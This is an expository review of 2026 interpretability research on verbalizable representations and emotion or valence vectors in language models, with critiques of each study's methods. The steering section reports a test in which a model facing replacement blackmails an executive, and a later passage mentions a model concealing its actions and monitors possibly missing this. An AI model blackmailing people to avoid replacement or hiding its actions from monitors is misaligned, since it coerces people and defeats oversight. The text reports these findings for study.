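Besides properties of the input and the next word, activations can represent words that the model could say if something prompted it to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, looks for these representations with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens computes how a small change in an activation would affect that word's score at the current position or any later one, averaged over a thousand prompts. The averaging picks out directions that tend to make a word sayable across many contexts, whether or not the model is about to say it in the current context.

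The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". Partway through that word, the lens showed "orange" over a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the last few. The paper calls these last layers "motor" layers because their content follows the next token. A direction taken from them may therefore represent the coming output rather than the property being studied.

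Most of an activation does not correspond to words the model is ready to say. For each concept, the researchers took the activation before the model's reply to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for other concepts. Only 6% to 7% of the variance of the resulting vectors lay along lens directions. But when the model had to name something it had thought of, that small part had most of the effect on its answer. Swapping it for another concept's part brought the new word into the top five candidates in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the vector. A difference of means will usually contain both parts, but a test that requires a verbal answer may detect only the smaller one.

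The rest of the activation can still matter for other behaviour. When the prompt contained a Spanish passage, swapping the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" made the model call the passage French. Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model's reports about the language and its ability to write in it evidently depend on different parts of the activation.

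In a network that learned by predicting the next word, no feature that the network uses is entirely separate from its outputs. Training reinforces a feature only for its effect on some output, so every feature shaped by training should contribute to an output eventually. The Jacobian lens even defines its directions by the words they promote. However, some decodable information may serve no output because it is left over from earlier processing, as much of the emotion information in the speech models seems to be.

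A feature that serves many outputs still differs from one that serves a single output. A push towards "Beijing" makes "Beijing" more likely whatever the question is. When the Anthropic researchers exchanged "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on what the prompt asked, which no fixed push towards one word can do. Over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such exchanges put the right new answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, so the evidence is much better for some concepts than for others.

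Inserting a new concept might also insert its answer, since a direction for "ant" could already contain some "six". The researchers tested this with questions that have an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across such questions, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This would be unexpected if the concept worked only through an answer contained in its direction.

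The corresponding test for a plural direction would use several outputs that have no words in common. Exchanging the singular value along that direction for the plural one should change "is" to "are", "it" to "they", and the answer to "How many are there?" from "one" to a larger number. If only the verb changes, the direction may only make "are" more likely.

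## A worked case: emotional valence in language models

A situation's valence (psychologists' term for how good or bad it is) is harder to isolate than grammatical number. Descriptions of bad situations usually contain words like "failed" or "died", so a network that only matches such words can look much like one that represents what happened. Several studies from 2026 searched for valence in activations, and between them they used contrast sets, minimal pairs, patching and steering.

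### Vectors from 205,200 stories

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words and 100 topics, and had the model write 12 short stories for every combination. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations and events. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model, averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, and computed

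vector for an emotion = average over its stories − average over all emotions

They also recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the principal components that explained half the variance in those activations, and removed these components from every vector.

These stories form contrast sets in which each emotion appears with the same 100 topics, so topic can't leak into a vector. But two stories on the same topic still differ in plot, gestures and vocabulary, and some of those differences correlate with the emotion. In the published samples, characters wipe their sweaty palms on their jeans in two of the five "nervous" stories, one "desperate" story and one "guilty" story, but in none of the "happy" ones. Banning the word "nervous" doesn't stop a direction from picking up sweaty palms. The neutral dialogues probably don't help either, because in them people ask an assistant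 for facts, code and other routine help.

Sofroniew and colleagues accept that the vectors are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds", but they did check whether the vectors contain the plots of the stories. When they steered the model with 12 of the vectors and asked "What just happened?", the model answered that it had no context and didn't recount events from the stories.

### Pairs that change only a number

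The researchers used minimal pairs to validate the vectors. One template is "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", where only the dose X changes, from safe to dangerous. The researchers recorded activations at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. As the dose rises, the score on the "afraid" vector rises and the score on "calm" falls, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same work.

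This is the studies' best evidence against word matching. No number is frightening by itself, and a reader has to know something about the drug to find a high dose alarming. The vectors also carry over to a new kind of text, since they came from stories written for a different purpose.

The weakness is that the scores are taken at the colon, where the model is preparing its reply, so a higher "afraid" score could mean that the reply will sound worried. In a separate experiment with eight prompts, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion scores at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the scores during the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. The model must have recognised the danger somewhere to produce a worried reply, but the vector may represent the tone of the reply rather than that recognition.

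A second Tylenol prompt partly separates the two. The user says "I feel really great right now", reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and adds that the pain is gone. At the changed digit, the early layers show no clear difference. In later layers, the "terrified" score is already higher for 8,000 mg before the user's message ends. Both prompts use the same cheerful words after the dose, so neither the vocabulary nor the user's stated mood explains the difference. The difference is still largest at the colon. Putting the same two numbers into a harmless sentence, such as one about steps walked, would show whether the digits alone contribute to it.

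Negation provides another test. In early layers, "feeling" and "not feeling" a given emotion produce similar scores at the emotion word. By the late layers, the score for the negated version drops to near zero, which wouldn't happen if the model only matched the word.

A third comparison is weaker. A user says that a marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the late layers, the "happy" score still differs between the two versions throughout the shared description. However, "hard" and "good" themselves convey emotional valence, and attention could be carrying that information forward.

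### Steering preferences and behaviour

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people, and had the model choose between every pair. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player's rating rises with each win. Then they steered on the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would then win 77% or 15% of the time, respectively. The original ratings ran from 521 to 2,885, so steering moved an activity by about a tenth of the range.

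The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors in all. The better a vector's score had predicted the model's preferences before steering, the more steering with it changed them (r = 0.85). A general disturbance of the model wouldn't follow the predicted order, so disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the effect. But these aren't 35 independent tests. If each vector contains a different amount of a single good–bad direction, that direction alone could produce the whole pattern. A vector's correlation with preference did depend strongly on the valence of its emotion word, as rated by Claude (r = 0.76).

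The steering was also very strong, at half the average length of an activation. With "blissful" steering at strength 0.3, the model described defrauding the elderly as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used for the ratings, its description was about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model no longer responding to the activity it was given.

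Much weaker steering changed behaviour in a blackmail test. The model plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. At strength 0.05, the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and the "calm" vector lowered it to 0%.

However, "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail. If the behaviour depended on one scale from bad to good, they should have had opposite effects. Perhaps the two emotions reduce blackmail for different reasons, or perhaps most pushes of that size disrupt the plan. Testing random directions that disturb the model equally, like those in Raj's study, would help distinguish these explanations.

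Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations influence its behaviour, but Anthropic states that "none of this tells us whether language models actually feel anything".

### Emotion or situation

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that the vectors may represent features of the situation rather than emotions. These features could include how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether the consequences are reversible. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction extracted from emotional stories would pick up these features too.

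Pairs that differ only in a number can't settle this, because a higher dose changes both the danger and the emotion that fits it. In the cheerful Tylenol prompt, the "terrified" vector follows the danger rather than the user's mood, which fits Peiris's reading. On either reading, the model does more than match words, but the objection matters for whether "valence" is the right label.

Peiris also cites results from Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In those results, emotion scores on the tasks that models preferred correlated with arousal, the intensity of an emotion, at 0.35 to 0.43, and with valence at −0.14 to 0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, valence predicted preference, and arousal was negatively related to preference.

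Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had analysed these episodes with dictionary features. If features for concealment were active while the emotion scores did not change, monitoring the emotion scores would miss dangerous behaviour. That finding would be important, but it wouldn't show what the vectors represent when they do respond.

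Minimal pairs could address that more directly by keeping the event fixed and changing what the person wanted. "My boss accepted my resignation" is good news for someone who was serious about leaving and bad news for someone who was bluffing. A valence direction should separate the two cases at the end of the sentence.

### Accepted, rejected and neutral messages

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, asked whether language models have internal structure for valence or only match surface tokens. The study uses three small chat models and compares good and bad versions of a message with a shared neutral one:

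- good: "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today."
- bad: "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today."
- neutral: "I just received an email about my PhD program today."

There are 100 good–neutral pairs and 100 bad–neutral pairs. Venkatesh scored the model's next-word probabilities as

score = average log-probability of positive words − average log-probability of negative words

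The positive words include "congratulations" and "wonderful". The words counted as negative are "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry", most of which aren't negative. The score therefore mainly compares congratulation with bland acknowledgement. Two other word lists gave average effects with the same signs.

A "flip" occurs when the good message raises the score above the neutral one and the bad message lowers it. Flips occurred in 69%, 80% and 85% of cases, which Venkatesh compares with a chance level of 50%. But if both signs were random and independent, a flip would occur only ½ × ½ = 25% of the time, so the results are further above chance than Venkatesh reports. A model that responded only to the topic would move both scores the same way and never produce a flip.

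They also add little to the simpler results in the same paper. Multiplying the share of good messages that raise the score by the share of bad messages that lower it gives almost exactly the flip rate:

| Model | Good news raises score | Bad news lowers score | Product | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 88% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92% | 86% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 95% | 85% | 85% |

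The larger problem is that a flip is evidence only about outputs, and the words "accepted" and "rejected" alone indicate the valence. A model that had learned only that "congratulations" rarely follows "rejected" would pass the test. Venkatesh fairly concludes that the test rules out topic detection, but it does not rule out word matching.

Crossing the words with the outcomes, so that positive words also describe bad news and negative words also describe good news, would fix this. For example, "The court rejected the lawsuit against me" is good news, and "The court accepted the lawsuit against me" is bad. One of Venkatesh's examples comes close, since a biopsy that "came back positive" is bad news, but the message also mentions further treatment. Another example changes the topic, comparing a message about regaining weight with a neutral one about a hiking trail.

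### Where the patches went

Venkatesh's main finding is that patching activations from the good message into the neutral one had its largest effect at 53% to 66% of the network's depth, while for the bad message the largest effect was at 14% to 27%. Venkatesh interprets this as a sign that models process the two kinds of valence separately.

The interpretation of the patching results depends on which token positions the patches replaced, because replacing all of them gives the same result at every layer. The paper's description of the method doesn't specify positions, but the heatmaps in the appendix show one position at a time. If the patches replaced all positions, the patch effect would equal the change in score between the two messages, so the effect and the change should be very closely correlated. For good news, Venkatesh reports correlations of only 0.11 to 0.37, so the patches probably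 replaced single positions.

Single-position patches raise a different problem, because the messages differ in several words. If each word is one token, "rejected" lines up with "an" in the neutral message. Patching there in an early layer is much like changing the prompt to "I just received rejected email about my PhD program today". This garbled message still suggests bad news, and garbling alone may make congratulations less likely. Raising the score is harder, because the model has to interpret the message as good news. This could produce the early peak for bad news even if the model handles good and bad news in the same way.

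Venkatesh offers the related explanation that words such as "rejected" and "failed" are easier to detect without context. Patching in an irrelevant word at the same position would show how much of the effect comes from disruption alone. It is also unclear from the paper whether the "maximum" effect for bad news means the largest drop in the score or the highest value.

The steering results have a similar weakness. Venkatesh took the average difference between good-news and neutral messages at the last token and added it to 50 neutral prompts, such as one about borrowing a library book. The score rose for 92% to 100% of them. But at the last token of a good-news message, the model is about to congratulate the user, so the direction may only make congratulations more likely. The corresponding bad-news direction moved the Llama model's score the wrong way and had a weaker, flatter effect on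 the Qwen models. Venkatesh does not report a comparison with random directions.

### Replications in open models

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations, so two groups repeated the extraction of emotion vectors on open models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B with stories written by the two models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 205,200 new stories and ran them through Gemma-2-27B, a model without chat training.

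Both studies tested whether the first principal component of the emotion vectors correlates with human ratings of valence. In Claude, the correlation was 0.81. Van der Ben and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. These are the best values from 31 and 40 layers, which biases them upwards, but they are too high to be explained by choosing the best layer. Hollowell, who fixed the layer in advance, found a correlation of 0.72.

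The result is solid, but it provides little evidence about word matching. Sofroniew and colleagues had suggested that simple word embeddings might show a similar structure, and Hollowell tested this. He averaged the static embeddings of the tokens in each story, without running any of the network's layers, and built emotion vectors from those averages. The correlation with valence was already 0.48, and the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96. In a hand-checked sample of 300 stories, none contained the emotion word it was supposed to avoid, so this structure must come largely from other words, such as those for gestures and settings. The network's layers strengthen the valence pattern, but much of it is already present in the static embeddings.

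Another of Hollowell's results looks stronger than it is, because it follows partly from arithmetic. Emotion vectors that point in similar directions also tend to have high scores on the same tokens of ordinary text, with a correlation of 0.907 between the two kinds of similarity. If activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between the scores on two vectors would equal their cosine similarity, whatever the vectors represented. Random directions with the same angles between them would provide a baseline.

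The vectors evidently don't just detect the name of the emotion, because when a document contained the emotion word, the highest score fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. But at least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that have no conceptual content of their own. Attention may have gathered the emotional context at those tokens, or the vectors may contain something unrelated to emotion.

The models also differ in the layers where valence correlates with the first component. In Apertus, the correlation is near zero for the first half of the network and then rises sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B, with stories written by Apertus, it peaks early and falls to near zero by layer 18. The overall geometry of the emotion vectors hardly changes at that point, so the valence information is probably still present, and the first component may be following something else. Fitting a direction to the valence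 ratings at each layer would test this. Noise could also contribute, since van der Ben and colleagues used nine stories per emotion from each writer, compared with 1,200 in the Claude study.

Arousal replicated less well. The second component's correlation with human arousal ratings reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma but only 0.21 with those written by Apertus. Hollowell found 0.67, close to Claude's 0.66, but the match disappeared when he fitted the components to only the 45 emotions with human ratings.

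Neither replication includes steering or number-only pairs, so the best evidence against word matching still comes from one closed model. The most useful next experiment would be to run the Tylenol pairs on an open model and swap activations between the low-dose and high-dose prompts at a shared word after the number. If the model uses valence, the swap should change several outputs that have no words in common, such as the tone of the reply, the advice about seeing a doctor, and a numerical rating of the situation.

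The table compares each result with the four claims about outputs, activations, decodability and use. "Partly" means words, the coming reply or general disruption could still explain the result, and a dash means the result doesn't address the claim.

| Result | Outputs differ | Activations differ | Decodable in new cases | Used | Missing experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number-only prompts (Sofroniew and colleagues) | – | Yes | Yes | – | Exchange activations between low and high doses |
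| Steering of preferences and blackmail (Sofroniew and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Random directions that disturb the model equally |
| Sign flips (Venkatesh) | Yes | – | – | – | Good news with "rejected", bad news with "accepted" |
| Patching by layer (Venkatesh) | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Patch in an irrelevant word at the same position |
| Steering of neutral prompts (Venkatesh) | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Random directions, and outputs other than congratulations |
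| Geometry in open models (van der Ben and colleagues; Hollowell) | – | Yes | Partly | – | Number-only prompts and steering |
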